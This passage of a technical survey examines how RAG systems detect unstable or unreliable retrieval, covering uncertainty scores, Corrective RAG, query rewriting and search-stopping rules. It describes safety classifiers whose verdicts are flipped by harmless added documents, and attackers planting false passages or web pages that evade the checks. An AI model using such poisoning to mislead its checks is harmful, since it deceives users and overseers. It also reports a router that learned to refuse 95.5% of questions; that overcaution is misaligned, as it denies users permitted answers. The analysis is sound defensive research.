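Adding passages can lower such scores without making the answer any more reliable. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, tested seven scores on two 7-billion-parameter models. One of the scores acts roughly as a count of the distinct meanings among ten sampled answers. For Mistral on PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure entities, it averaged 4.18 with no passages and 1.08 with the correct passage. It also averaged 1.08 with irrelevant passages. (A model that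 replies every time that the text does not contain the answer would look just as unanimous.)

The researchers compare the model's answer with passages to its answer without them, and set out five conditions, or axioms, for how the uncertainty should change:

| Axiom | Answer after adding passages | Relation of the passages to the answers | Uncertainty should | Existing scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
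| 1 | Same | They support it | Fall | Satisfied |
| 2 | Same | They contradict it | Rise | Violated |
| 3 | Changed | They support the new answer and contradict the old one | Fall | Satisfied |
| 4 | Changed | They support the old answer and contradict the new one | Rise | Violated |
| 5 | Same | They are unrelated to it | Stay about the same | Mostly violated |

Passing axioms 1 and 3 is only weak evidence that an uncertainty score is sound, because a score that falls whenever passages are present satisfies every axiom that requires a fall, even though it violates every axiom that requires a rise.

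The repair multiplies the original uncertainty by a factor that depends on the passages:

factor = k₄ − (k₁E + k₂R₁ + k₃R₂)

E measures whether the answers with and without passages agree. R₁ measures how well the passages support the answer given without them, and R₂ measures how well they support the answer given with them. All three run from 0 to 1. The best version measures support with MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, and sets k₁ to k₄ at 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 and 1.20. If the two answers agree and the passages fully support them, the factor is 1.20 − 1.00 = 0.20. If the answers differ and the passages support neither, the factor is 1.20, so the same raw uncertainty counts six times as much. Since k₃ is the largest weight inside the brackets, most of the correction comes from testing whether the passages support the answer given with them.

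This correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama 2 from 0.67 to 0.76 on Natural Questions, from 0.73 to 0.80 on TriviaQA and from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA. The score also satisfied axiom 4 more often on all three datasets. The share of cases that satisfied axiom 2 rose from 36% to 50% on TriviaQA, but stayed at 32% on PopQA and fell slightly on Natural Questions. Soudani and colleagues did not test the correction on axiom 5. The correction requires an additional call to generate an answer without passages and a run of the fact-checking model.

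The assumptions behind the axioms are a larger problem for a stability check. The axioms assume that the passages are true and do not contradict one another, so they do not cover the leave question with its two policies. If a model switches to an answer that an attacker planted in a false passage, axiom 3 applies and the model's uncertainty should fall. The correction would reinforce this drop, because the planted passage fully supports the planted answer.

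### Scoring passages for a particular model

Another approach trains a small, separate model to recognise passages from which the main model answers badly. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, give the main model a training question with one passage at a time. They define the passage's utility as the average of whether the answer was correct (0 or 1) and how strongly the passage supports it (from 0 to 1). The small model learns to predict this utility from the question and passage alone. On a live question, it scores all five retrieved passages, and the system uses the highest score as its confidence.

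The researchers compared this score with several others on six datasets. The table shows the range of AUROC for two of the main models they tested:

| Score | Extra work per question | Gemma 2 (9B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer perplexity | Almost none | 0.51–0.68 | 0.60–0.83 |
| Semantic entropy | Ten sampled answers | 0.57–0.73 | 0.58–0.79 |
| The model's judgement of its own answer | Ten sampled answers and a long prompt | 0.62–0.81 | 0.67–0.88 |
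| Passage utility | One run of a small model per passage | 0.70–0.84 | 0.76–0.86 |

Passage utility had its clearest advantage on RefuNQ, whose questions ask about things that do not exist. It reached 0.80 to 0.82 there across three models, while none of the other scores in the comparison exceeded 0.68. On TriviaQA with Llama, however, the model's judgement of its own answer reached 0.88 and passage utility reached 0.78.

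Some of the strongest evidence that a check on passages can predict wrong answers comes from a test of Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters. When the model answered only the 80% of questions with the highest passage utility, its average accuracy rose from 65% to 74%. If those averages applied to a single pool of 1,000 questions, the system would withhold 200 answers, about 142 of them wrong and 58 right.

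But the score requires training that the table does not show. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata train a separate predictor for each main model and dataset, using questions with known answers. Taking the highest score also hides conflict between passages. In the leave question, one clear passage from the current policy could give the whole set a high score, and the two passages from the old policy could not lower it.

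### Verdicts that change with the surrounding text

Some systems ask a language model to grade the retrieved passages. This check is itself unstable if the model's verdict depends on text that should not matter. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested for this problem in safety classifiers, which are language models that label a request or an answer as safe or unsafe. Five classifiers received the same 6,795 harmful requests with and without five harmless Wikipedia documents.

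Adding the documents changed the verdict on the request in 10.9% of cases on average, from 3% to 24% depending on the classifier. On average, 72% of these changes reversed a correct verdict. When the classifiers judged answers instead of requests, the documents changed 8.4% of verdicts. Of 150 such changes labelled by hand, 64% reversed a correct verdict.

One document caused much of the effect, and adding more made only a modest difference. About 14% of the verdicts on harmless requests changed, mostly from wrong to right. The likely explanation is that surrounding a request with an ordinary encyclopedia article biases the verdict towards "safe", which corrects errors on harmless requests but causes them on harmful ones.

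Simple remedies helped little. With more reasoning, one classifier changed its verdicts less often, by about 0.5 percentage points on requests and 1.5 on answers. She and colleagues also told the classifiers to ignore retrieved documents. Three of the five then changed their verdicts on requests less often, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes were mistakes.

This is only indirect evidence about retrieval checks that use a language model, because the classifiers judged harm and not the quality of evidence. A retrieval grader also has to read the passages, so it cannot ignore them, but it could plausibly grade the same passage differently depending on its neighbours. Designers can test for this by adding an unrelated passage to the grader's prompt and counting how many grades change.

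### What a check does to 1,000 answers

An invented example shows what these levels of accuracy mean in use. A system gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. A check flags 70% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Right | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Of the 250 flagged answers, 70 are wrong, or 28%. Of the 750 others, 30 are wrong, or 4%.

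If the system labels or refuses every flagged answer, its coverage is 75%, since 750 of the 1,000 questions get an ordinary answer. Its selective accuracy, the accuracy within that share, is 720/750, or 96%, compared with 90% for all the answers. In general, if e is the share of answers that are wrong, t the share of wrong answers flagged and f the share of right answers flagged, then

coverage = 1 − et − (1 − e)f

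selective accuracy = (1 − e)(1 − f) / coverage

The check does well on both measures, yet 72% of its flags fall on right answers. Right answers are nine times as common as wrong ones, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the same check would flag 14 wrong answers and 196 right ones, so only 7% of its flags would fall on wrong answers.

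Moving the threshold trades coverage against selective accuracy. To calculate how much, suppose that the risk scores of right and wrong answers form bell curves of equal width. The check in the example then has an AUROC of about 0.83. Other thresholds on the same score would give these results:

| Right answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Share of flags that are justified |
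|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 92% | 93.3% | 46% |
| 20% | 70% | 75% | 96.0% | 28% |
| 40% | 87% | 55% | 97.6% | 19% |

An AUROC of 0.83 is near the top of the range for passage utility. A score with an AUROC of 0.65 would catch only about 38% of the wrong answers while flagging the same 20% of right ones. Selective accuracy would then be 92% at 78% coverage, a small improvement for withholding or labelling more than a fifth of the answers.

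### Choosing a response by its cost

The best threshold depends on how bad each outcome is. The numbers in this example are all invented, including the effects of labels and wider searches. Suppose an unlabelled wrong answer gets 20 penalty points. A label adds 1 point for the reader's time but halves the penalty for a wrong answer, because some readers check it. A refusal gets 4 points. Widening the search adds half a point for the delay. It also corrects 20 of the 70 flagged wrong answers but makes 5 of the 180 flagged right answers wrong, leaving 55 wrong.

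The table gives the cost of each response to the 250 flagged answers, and repeats the calculation with cheaper and more expensive errors:

| Response | Error costs 5 | Error costs 20 | Error costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer normally | 350 | 1,400 | 3,500 |
| Label | 425 | 950 | 2,000 |
| Refuse | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Widen, then answer normally | 400 | 1,225 | 2,875 |
| Widen, then label | 512.5 | 925 | 1,750 |

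The system should ignore the flag when the penalty for an error is 5 points, and refuse to answer when it is 50. At 20 points, labelling, refusing, and widening with a label lead to nearly the same total penalty, so small changes in the assumptions would change the choice. Each of the 30 wrong answers that the check missed adds 5, 20 or 50 points to the total, whatever the system does with the flagged answers.

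The same costs can give separate thresholds for different responses. Write p for the chance that a particular answer is wrong and keep the cost of an error at 20. Answering normally has an expected cost of 20p, labelling costs 1 + 10p and refusing costs 4. Labelling becomes cheaper than answering normally when

20p > 1 + 10p, or p > 10%

and refusing becomes cheaper than labelling when

1 + 10p > 4, or p > 30%

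So the system should answer normally when the risk of a wrong answer is below 10%, label the answer when the risk is between 10% and 30%, and refuse above 30%. The flagged answers in the example have an average risk of 28%, close to the upper threshold, which is why labelling and refusing them lead to almost the same expected loss. A system with a risk estimate for each answer could do better by labelling some flagged answers and refusing others. Corrective RAG also uses more than one threshold, but applies them to the evidence instead of the finished answer.

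To use these rules, the designers have to convert a boundary margin, such as 0.002, into a probability that the answer is wrong. They can do this by collecting past questions with known answers, grouping them by margin and calculating the error rate in each group. If 12% of the answers with margins below 0.005 were wrong, a new answer in that group has an estimated risk of 12%. This process, called calibration, lets the designers interpret the margin as a risk, but it does not make the margin any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. If every group had the same error rate, the margin would be useless for predicting errors, however carefully the designers had calibrated it.

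### Guarantees and when they weaken

A calibrated threshold can also come with a statistical guarantee. Suppose the designers have the risk scores of 99 past wrong answers, with no ties, and set the threshold at the 30th lowest. The check flags every answer that scores at or above it. If the next wrong answer comes from the same source as the first 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks in the combined list. The check misses it only if its score takes one of the 30 lowest ranks, which has a 30% chance of happening.

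More generally, with n past wrong answers and a threshold at the jth lowest score, the chance of missing a new wrong answer is j/(n + 1). This holds even if the scores are not normally distributed or do not predict wrong answers well. A useless score would have the same chance of missing a wrong answer, but it would also flag about 70% of the right answers.

Designers may prefer a guarantee about selective accuracy. Suppose they fix the threshold, then test it on new questions and find that 30 of 750 unflagged answers are wrong. A standard binomial calculation gives an upper limit of about 5.4% on the true error rate, with 95% confidence. If 3 of only 75 unflagged answers are wrong, the observed rate is still 4%, but the upper limit is about 10%. These limits are too low if designers choose the threshold by trying several on the same questions, unless they correct for having tried several.

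Both guarantees hold only on average across the kinds of questions in the test. A threshold that misses 30% of wrong answers overall could miss 10% of those about office addresses and 60% of those about leave. Both guarantees also require new questions, passages and answers to resemble those in the test. A different embedding model changes the scores, and a larger k shrinks the margins. A batch of outdated policies can produce wrong answers with wide margins and therefore low risk scores. The system can still apply the old threshold in these cases, but the guarantee no longer holds.

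Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAGScope*, measured how much performance can drop when the data changes. Their checks score a finished answer mainly by how much of its wording appears in the retrieved text, so they test support rather than the stability of retrieval. They trained one version on 14,900 examples from six sources. Its AUROC was 0.879 when training and test examples came from the same sources, but averaged 0.466, slightly worse than guessing, when they held out one source at a time. On one held-out source it fell to 0.218, so the score ranked most pairs of good and bad answers in the wrong order.

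The simplest score Liu and colleagues tried is the share of an answer's significant words that do not appear in the passages. It needs no training and averaged 0.644 on the same sources. Training only on examples from the new source gave 0.639 with 25 labelled answers, 0.665 with 50 and 0.685 with 200. They therefore recommend the untrained score until labels from the new source are available. Fifty labels are enough to do slightly better than the untrained score, but far too few for tight guarantees about rare errors.

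The guarantee assumes that the next wrong answer is a random draw from the same source as the earlier ones. An attacker can break this assumption by choosing passages that produce wrong answers with low risk scores. A planted set of passages probably has a wide margin, so a margin check could miss far more than 30% of the resulting errors. Recalibrating on known attacks helps only if the next attack resembles them, and it takes time, during which the attacker can adapt again.

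### A risk threshold, a review queue and a router

*Beyond Semantic Relevance* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes CoRM-RAG, a system that applies a risk threshold before the model answers. It mainly addresses questions that contain a false belief, such as "How does shark cartilage stop tumors?" A search for similar text may return pages that contain the same mistake.

To train the check, the researchers use a language model to rewrite questions with known answers. One rewritten question asks, "In Michelangelo's portrait that we call the Mona Lisa, who did the painting?" Others contain false historical or numerical claims, or end with an irrelevant remark. A large model then answers every version with one passage at a time. A passage's robustness score is the share of the K rewritten questions that the model still answers correctly with it:

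s = (number of correct answers) / K

A smaller model, the evidence critic, learns to predict this score from a question and a passage. At run time, it scores and reranks the retrieved passages, and the system abstains if the highest score is below a threshold γ. Liu and colleagues report that this method is more accurate than strong retrievers and rerankers on misleading questions, and that its decisions about when to abstain are useful.

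This resembles a paraphrase test, but the system generates the difficult wordings during training, so a live question needs only one run of the critic per passage. Like passage utility, the threshold uses only the best passage and ignores disagreement among the rest. An old leave policy that states its number clearly might also withstand misleading wordings, so the check could miss that the policy is out of date.

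RAGScope runs after the answer and sorts the answers by risk. The designers choose how many answers to send to a reviewer and how many to accept automatically, instead of choosing a risk level. On 2,700 answers, of which 35% contained unsupported text, Liu and colleagues found that 74.8% of the riskiest tenth were unsupported. Among the safest half, 14.1% were. Multiplying these figures out gives three groups:

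| Group | Answers | Unsupported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 10%, for review | 270 | about 202 | 75% |
| Middle 40% | 1,080 | about 551 | 51% |
| Safest 50%, for automatic acceptance | 1,350 | about 190 | 14% |

The riskiest tenth of answers is worth reviewing, but it contains only about a fifth of the unsupported ones. More than half are in the middle group, which needs either more reviewers or a stronger check. Accepting the safest half of outputs for each task left 6.7% unsupported in question answering but 53.6% in text written from structured data, so each task needs its own threshold. The signal also measures only whether the passages support the answer, so an answer copied from an outdated leave policy would look safe.

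The router in *SLO-Conditioned Action Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* learns which response to choose instead of applying a fixed threshold. It has five actions: retrieve 2, 5 or 10 passages with the guarded prompt, retrieve 5 with the ordinary prompt, or refuse without searching. The training procedure tries all five on each question and scores them with a formula much like the cost table above:

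reward = w₁ × accuracy − w₂ × token cost − w₃ × hallucination + w₄ × refusal score

The refusal score is positive for a correct refusal and negative for a mistaken one. The router learns to predict the best action from the question's embedding and a few simple features, including indicators computed from retrieval scores.

With weights that favoured quality, the router answered 27.5% of 200 test questions correctly, compared with 25% for a fixed system that always retrieved two passages with the guarded prompt. The difference is five questions, with no confidence interval, and the router used 359 tokens per question, compared with the fixed system's 244. Another version of the router gave more weight to training questions where one action was clearly best. It chose actions that use many tokens more often and found more of the correct passages, but its average reward fell well below that of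 the fixed system.

With weights that favoured low cost, the router refused 95.5% of the questions and answered 1.5% correctly. The paper calls this refusal collapse and attributes it to a reward that favours refusing too strongly. The training method must also have contributed, because the router averaged −0.364 under the same reward, while the fixed two-passage system averaged −0.017. A limit on the share of refusals would prevent this particular failure, and comparing the router with each fixed action on new questions would have revealed it before deployment.

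## Widening or replacing the search

A label or a refusal leaves the evidence as it was. When a check fails, the system can instead look for better evidence, and the right way to do that depends on the fault:

| Move | What it could repair | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Raise k | A near tie at the cutoff | Missing evidence and conflicts |
| Rewrite the query | A set that depends on the user's choice of words | Missing evidence and conflicts |
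| Search another source | Evidence missing from the collection | Conflicts, unless the new source has more authority |
| Look for evidence on one disputed claim | Passages that support different answers | Errors that all the sources share |

The leave question has both a near tie and a conflict, so one move may not be enough.

### Raising k

Raising k moves the cutoff further down the list, which ends a near tie, but in the leave question it would keep the two old-policy passages. If nobody had uploaded the current policy, the system could not retrieve it at any value of k. A system can also widen the search first and filter the results afterwards, as GuardRAG does.

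A larger k finds more of the right passages, but the answers can still get worse. Muthyam ran one pipeline 56 times on the same 500 questions. In 32 of the runs, only the passage length, k and the use of a reranker varied. The averages for each k were:

| k | Right source retrieved | Answer text in the prompt | F1 of the answers | Tokens in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 0.510 | 242 |
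| 3 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 0.540 | 341 |
| 4 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 0.474 | 425 |
| 5 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 0.426 | 470 |

F1 fell most with 120-token passages. It dropped from 0.556 with three passages to 0.242 with five, even though the share of questions with the answer text in the prompt rose from 76.6% to 81.8%.

Muthyam suggests that the extra text distracts the model or exceeds its input limit. The input limit probably explains much of the drop. The model, FLAN-T5-base, is small and old, and the pipeline cut its input at 512 tokens. The question came after the passages, so truncating the end of a long prompt could have removed it. The results are also too irregular for distraction alone to explain. With 140-token passages, F1 rose from 0.322 at k = 4 to 0.524 at k = 5.

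The runs in which Muthyam replaced some passages with random ones are closer to the situation in which a check would raise k. With 80-token passages, raising k from 2 to 5 increased F1 from 0.423 to 0.519. With 140-token passages, it lowered F1 slightly, from 0.508 to 0.489.

*A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) offers an explanation for such differences. Further passages mostly add noise if the best passage usually comes first, but they add a chance of finding the answer if it often doesn't. In the paper's tests, answers were best with one or two passages from the strongest retriever and about three from ColBERT, while answers based on the weaker BM25 kept improving up to five. This suggests raising k only for queries whose retrieval looks doubtful. But in *LooGLE v2* (2025), where tasks draw on evidence scattered through a long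 text, accuracy generally fell as fewer passages were retrieved.

Recent models tolerate long prompts better than FLAN-T5 does. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), GPT-5 scored 100% on questions that need one piece of evidence at every length from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, though the step sizes in the scores suggest only 16 questions per length. On harder tests, models still do worse with longer prompts. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), all 26 models compared at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens did worse at the longer length. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found large drops in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, even when they could still locate the evidence. But going from five passages to eight adds at most a few thousand tokens, so for a recent model, the content of the extra passages is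 probably a bigger risk than their length, especially if they contain more of the old policy.

### Rewriting the query

Rewriting the query is the natural response when a paraphrase test shows that the retrieved set depends on wording. If the company's documents say "annual leave" and the employee writes "days off", a rewritten query may match the documents better.

In *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026), rewriting queries with a language model lowered nDCG@10 by 9.0% on a set of financial questions, raised it by 5.1% on COVID-19 questions and made no clear difference on scientific claims. The gain came from only 50 queries and was marginal after a statistical correction. Even a perfect choice between the original and rewritten version of each query would have added at most about 3 percentage points. That limit is discouraging for a check whose only response is to rewrite, because even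 a perfect trigger could not exceed it with the same rewrites.

The benefit also depends on the retriever. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025) found that rewriting consistently hurt the best retriever it tested but helped weaker ones. *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (2025) found that adding model-written text to a query can badly hurt retrieval when the model knows little about the subject, and that it favours the most popular reading of an ambiguous query. Both problems could affect a company assistant, since a general-purpose model might turn a question about one firm's carry-over rule into one about employment law.

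A more cautious design keeps the original query alongside the reworded one and merges their results. *Entropic Claim Resolution* (Di Gioia, 2026) merges the results of several search methods by reciprocal rank fusion, which would also work for two wordings. Each passage scores the sum of 1/(60 + rank) over the lists that contain it. A passage ranked sixth in both lists scores 2/66, or 0.030, and one ranked first in a single list scores 1/61, or 0.016. The merged list therefore favours passages that both wordings retrieve, including hubs, which appear in the results for many queries.

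### Corrective RAG

A system whose collection lacks the answer has to search elsewhere. Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, describe what they believe was the first design to correct a search that has gone wrong. (Its abbreviation, CRAG, is also the name of an unrelated benchmark.) It works as follows:

1. A retriever returns about ten passages.
2. An evaluator, a T5 model with 0.77 billion parameters, reads the question with each passage separately and gives a relevance score from −1 to 1.
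3. Two thresholds turn these scores into a verdict on the whole set. The verdict is Correct if at least one passage scores above the upper threshold, Incorrect if every passage scores below the lower one, and Ambiguous in all other cases.
4. After a Correct verdict, the system refines the passages. It splits them into strips of a few sentences, scores each strip with the same evaluator, drops those below −0.5 and joins up to five of the rest.
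5. After an Incorrect verdict, the system discards the passages and searches the web. ChatGPT reduces the question to at most three keywords, Google returns pages, with Wikipedia preferred, and the evaluator selects paragraphs from them.
6. After an Ambiguous verdict, the model receives both the refined passages and the selected web text.

For a set of PopQA questions about rarely viewed Wikipedia subjects, Yan and colleagues set the thresholds at 0.59 and −0.99. The lowest possible score is −1, so the system discards its passages only if the evaluator scores every one of them below −0.99. A single passage at −0.98 makes the verdict Ambiguous and keeps the collection in use.

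Even so, 18.2% of the questions in a later reproduction received the Incorrect verdict. The evaluator was trained on passages labelled either 1 or −1, so its scores probably cluster near those two values. A score of −0.99 is therefore not a 99% probability that a passage is irrelevant, and designers who train another evaluator have to choose new thresholds.

Yan and colleagues tested the system with two versions of LLaMA-2, one of them trained for Self-RAG, a method in which the model judges its own retrieval. The table gives accuracy on PopQA:

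| System | LLaMA-2 (7B) | Self-RAG version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 50.5% | 52.8% |
| Ordinary RAG, with web results added to every question | 52.2% | 53.8% |
| Corrective RAG | 54.9% | 59.8% |
| Corrective RAG without refinement | 49.8% | 54.2% |
| Corrective RAG with Incorrect cases treated as Ambiguous | 54.4% | 59.5% |
| Web search alone for every question | 47.0% | 48.5% |

Most of the measured benefit seems to come from refinement, which chooses better sentences. Without it, accuracy fell by more than 5 points, to about the level of ordinary RAG. Discarding the passages after an Incorrect verdict, instead of keeping them alongside the web results, raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.5 points, or about four to seven of the 1,399 questions. Searching the web instead of the collection for every question did worse than ordinary RAG.

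The evaluator tests relevance, so it would not detect the conflict in the leave question. One high-scoring passage is enough for a Correct verdict, and refinement would probably keep sentences from both policies because both are on topic.

### What the reproduction recovered

Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, kept the trained evaluator and its PopQA thresholds but replaced the other main components with free ones. Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) replaced LLaMA-2, Wikipedia's search interface replaced Google, and fixed rules replaced the ChatGPT step that extracts keywords. This version answered 54.4% of 1,385 PopQA questions correctly, close to the original's 54.9%. A baseline that read only the top passage reached 51.4%.

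However, the 54.4% came from a run without outside search. With Wikipedia search, accuracy was 53.2%. The search raised accuracy on the Ambiguous questions from 19.3% to 23.0%, which alone would add about 1 point overall, so losses on the other questions must have outweighed that gain. These are single runs, and small differences may be chance. Still, the reproduction supports the evaluator and the refinement step much better than it supports the second search.

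In the run without a search, the verdicts separated easy questions from hard ones:

| Verdict | Share of questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54.4% | 78.1% |
| Ambiguous | 27.4% | 19.3% |
| Incorrect | 18.2% | 36.1% |

Counting every verdict other than Correct as a warning would flag about 74% of the wrong answers and 22% of the right ones. That is strong for a check that runs before the model writes anything. But the evaluator's training questions came from the same dataset, and the system treated the three groups differently, which also affected their accuracy.

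Yalavarthi used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word raises or lowers a score, to find out what affects the evaluator's scores. For the question "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?", the word "Henry" contributed +0.150 when the passage was about Feilden and −0.280 when it was about mitochondria. A correct passage about who directed *Titanic* scored low, apparently because film titles were rare in training. Yalavarthi concludes that the evaluator mainly matches names, though this conclusion is based on nine examples.

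Results on other questions fit that explanation. The questions in a science test seldom name a person, and the evaluator gave 88.3% of them an Ambiguous verdict. On PopQA questions about someone's religion, the most common verdict was Correct, but only 5% of the answers were right. A passage can match the person's name without mentioning their religion. The leave question contains no name, so this evaluator might well trigger an unnecessary web search for it.

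### Evidence for one disputed claim

A system can also search for the particular statement in doubt. In FLARE, an early example from *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the model drafts its next sentence without retrieved passages. If any token in the draft has a probability below a threshold, the system turns the sentence into a search query and the model rewrites it using the results. The trigger is the model's confidence, so FLARE doesn't test whether retrieval is stable.

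An error in the model's draft can misdirect the search. If the model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, a search for that sentence may return pages about the wrong university. FLARE therefore removes the doubtful words from the query or turns them into a question. On questions that need two facts, it answered 51.0% correctly, compared with 39.4% for a single search at the start. But on a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy dropped once the system searched for more than half of its sentences.

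Entropic Claim Resolution addresses conflicts more directly. It selects from claims that the system has already retrieved and runs no new search, but a similar rule could choose what to search for. The method lists the competing answers, gives them equal probabilities and measures the remaining uncertainty as entropy:

H = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a)

If the leave passages support either five days or ten, H starts at 1 bit. The method picks a claim, estimates from its records of supporting and contradicting evidence whether the claim is true, and updates the probabilities of the answers. It repeats these steps and stops successfully when H is at most 0.3 bits and the checked claims contain no explicit contradiction. With two answers, H falls to 0.3 bits when one reaches a probability of about 95%. If the claims or permitted rounds run out first, the method returns the competing answers with their probabilities.

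The method is meant to pick the claim that should reduce H the most. For the leave question, that might be the date on which the ten-day rule ended. A claim that both answers rely on, such as "unused leave can carry over", would not reduce H at all. But the working version uses a shortcut:

score = |p₊ − p₋| × H × confidence in the claim

Here p₊ is the total probability of the answers that cite the claim, and p₋ is the total for the rest. With two equally likely answers, a claim that only one cites scores |0.5 − 0.5| = 0 and a claim that both cite gets the highest possible score, so the shortcut ranks the useful claim last. A small bonus for claims that explicitly negate one already checked only partly offsets this, since "five days" is not a literal negation of "ten days". Di Gioia defends the preference for uneven splits as a way to reach a decision quickly. For a dispute between two policies,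 the exact expected reduction in H would be a better guide.

On 300 questions that needed several facts, the method got 29.7% exactly right, compared with 31.3% for ordinary selection by relevance. The stopping rule barely reduced the number of claims used per question, from 19.87 to 19.68. In a separate test with planted contradictions, the method left the answer unresolved for all 300 questions. This confirms that the rule detects explicit contradictions, but it provides no evidence that the rule improves answers, because the simplified answering program in that test was right less than 1% of the time under every condition.

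### Deciding when to stop

The returns from extra searches diminish quickly. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (Luo, 2026) tested Search-R1 on 200 questions that needed several facts. Accuracy was 18.5% with no search, 34.0% with one, 43.0% with two, 46.0% with three and 47.0% with four.

With Search-R1 controlling when to stop, 27.3% of its searches took place after it could already have answered correctly. Most of these searches only wasted time, but on 10 of the 200 questions the final answer was wrong even though a correct one had been available earlier.

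Recognising when to stop searching is hard. Luo trained a 2-billion-parameter model to do it and tested it on 800 further questions. The model reduced the number of searches by 3.7% and lowered accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points. It stopped early 69 times, including 27 times before the evidence was good enough for a correct answer. Its decisions to stop were right 62% of the time in the test, down from 91% during tuning, though the tuning figure was based on only 11 decisions. A fixed limit of two or three searches looks like a sensible default by comparison.

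The system in *Efficient RAG with Intent-Aware Retrieval and Semantics-Preserving Chunking* (2026) checks after each search whether the evidence covers everything the question asks for, and it searches at most three times. On HotpotQA, 72% of the questions needed one search, 23% needed two and 5% reached the limit of three, an average of 1.33.

The limit matters most for questions that have no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search improved accuracy on answerable questions by 24.0% on average but made models 12.8% worse at abstaining when they should. Models often searched repeatedly for something that did not exist, then answered anyway.

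### A bounded loop for the leave question

Researchers have tested the parts of a widening loop separately. Combined into one design, they might handle the leave question like this:

1. **Trigger.** The boundary margin is 0.002, below the threshold of 0.005. A natural language inference model also compares the five passages and finds that two of them contradict the other three. The system records both faults.
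2. **Second search.** The conflict affects the answer more than the near tie does, so the system deals with it first. It searches the human resources documents for the date on which each policy took effect. If the near tie were the only fault, it would just admit the sixth passage.
3. **Re-check.** The system removes passages from any policy that is no longer in force and tests whether the rest agree. Here, three passages remain and all give the same number.
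4. **Limit.** The system makes at most two extra searches. It stops sooner if a search returns nothing new.
5. **Fallback.** If the conflict remains, the system shows both numbers with their sources and a speculative label, or refuses and refers the employee to human resources. The choice depends on the cost of a wrong answer.

The re-check should test for the fault that started the loop. Repeating the margin test after raising k would be misleading, because margins normally shrink as k grows. A system that kept raising k until the margin passed the test could run for a long time, then stop at a gap that was wide only by chance.

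Repeated attempts also weaken any check. Suppose a check misses 30% of bad sets, and the system can try up to three searches and accept the first set that passes. If all three sets are bad and the attempts are independent, the chance of accepting one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Real attempts overlap, so the chance is probably lower, but still likely above 30%. To limit this, the system should keep the evidence from failed attempts. A new set that omits the old policy doesn't settle the conflict unless something in it explains why the old policy no longer applies.

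### Time and cost

A loop delays some queries more than others. If a quarter of queries fail the first check and half of those need a second extra search, the average is only 0.375 extra searches per query. Three quarters of users have no added delay, while one in eight waits for two more searches and two more checks.

Published timings often leave out part of this wait. Yan and colleagues report 0.51 seconds per question for Corrective RAG and 0.36 for ordinary RAG, but those figures cover only generating the answer, not retrieval or data processing, and so presumably also exclude querying Google and downloading pages. Luo counts searches but not the computation used by the model that decides when to stop. FLARE has to restart the language model after every search.

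Raising k avoids these extra rounds but gives the model more text to process. In Muthyam's runs, the average time per question rose from 1.55 seconds with two passages to 2.53 with five.

### Moving to the open web

A company controls what enters its own collection, but once a failed check sends the question to the web, anyone who can publish a page may be able to influence the answer. The upload gates and index scans that protect the collection don't cover outside pages. An evaluator that mainly matches names offers little protection, because an attacker can easily include the names from a question on a page.

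An attacker who plants a contradictory document to make the check fail might also control the web page that the system falls back on. This is an inference, and none of the tests of Corrective RAG included an attacker. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that web pages can be biased or unreliable, and they prefer Wikipedia for that reason.

Web pages written in good faith can also mislead. A web search about carrying over leave would return other employers' policies and summaries of national law. Many of these would closely match the question and might agree with one another, so they could pass both a relevance test and a stability test while giving the wrong number for this company.

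A web search also sends information out of the organisation. Corrective RAG sends the question to ChatGPT, which turns it into keywords for a Google search. That is harmless for a question about a film director, but an employee's question may mention a medical condition or an unannounced merger.

Designers can reduce these risks by restricting the search to approved sites, removing private details from the query and labelling web passages as such for both the model and the reader. They can also decide in advance which questions may go to the web. The leave question should not be one of them, because only the company's records can show which policy is in force.

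## Labels, refusals and the accuracy of the answers

If retrieval still fails the check after a wider search, the system can label the answer for the reader, warn the model that its evidence is weak and let it answer again, or refuse to answer. These responses are easy to confuse because the same failed check can trigger any of them, but they affect accuracy in different ways.

A label added after the model has finished does not change the answer. If 900 of 1,000 answers are right before labelling, 900 are right afterwards, though accuracy can be higher among the answers left unlabelled. A warning in the prompt reaches the model before it writes, so it can turn a wrong answer into a right one, a right answer into a wrong one, or either into a refusal. A refusal removes the answer, whether it was right or wrong.

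| Intervention | Effect on the answer | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Label added afterwards | None | Coverage, and accuracy among unlabelled answers |
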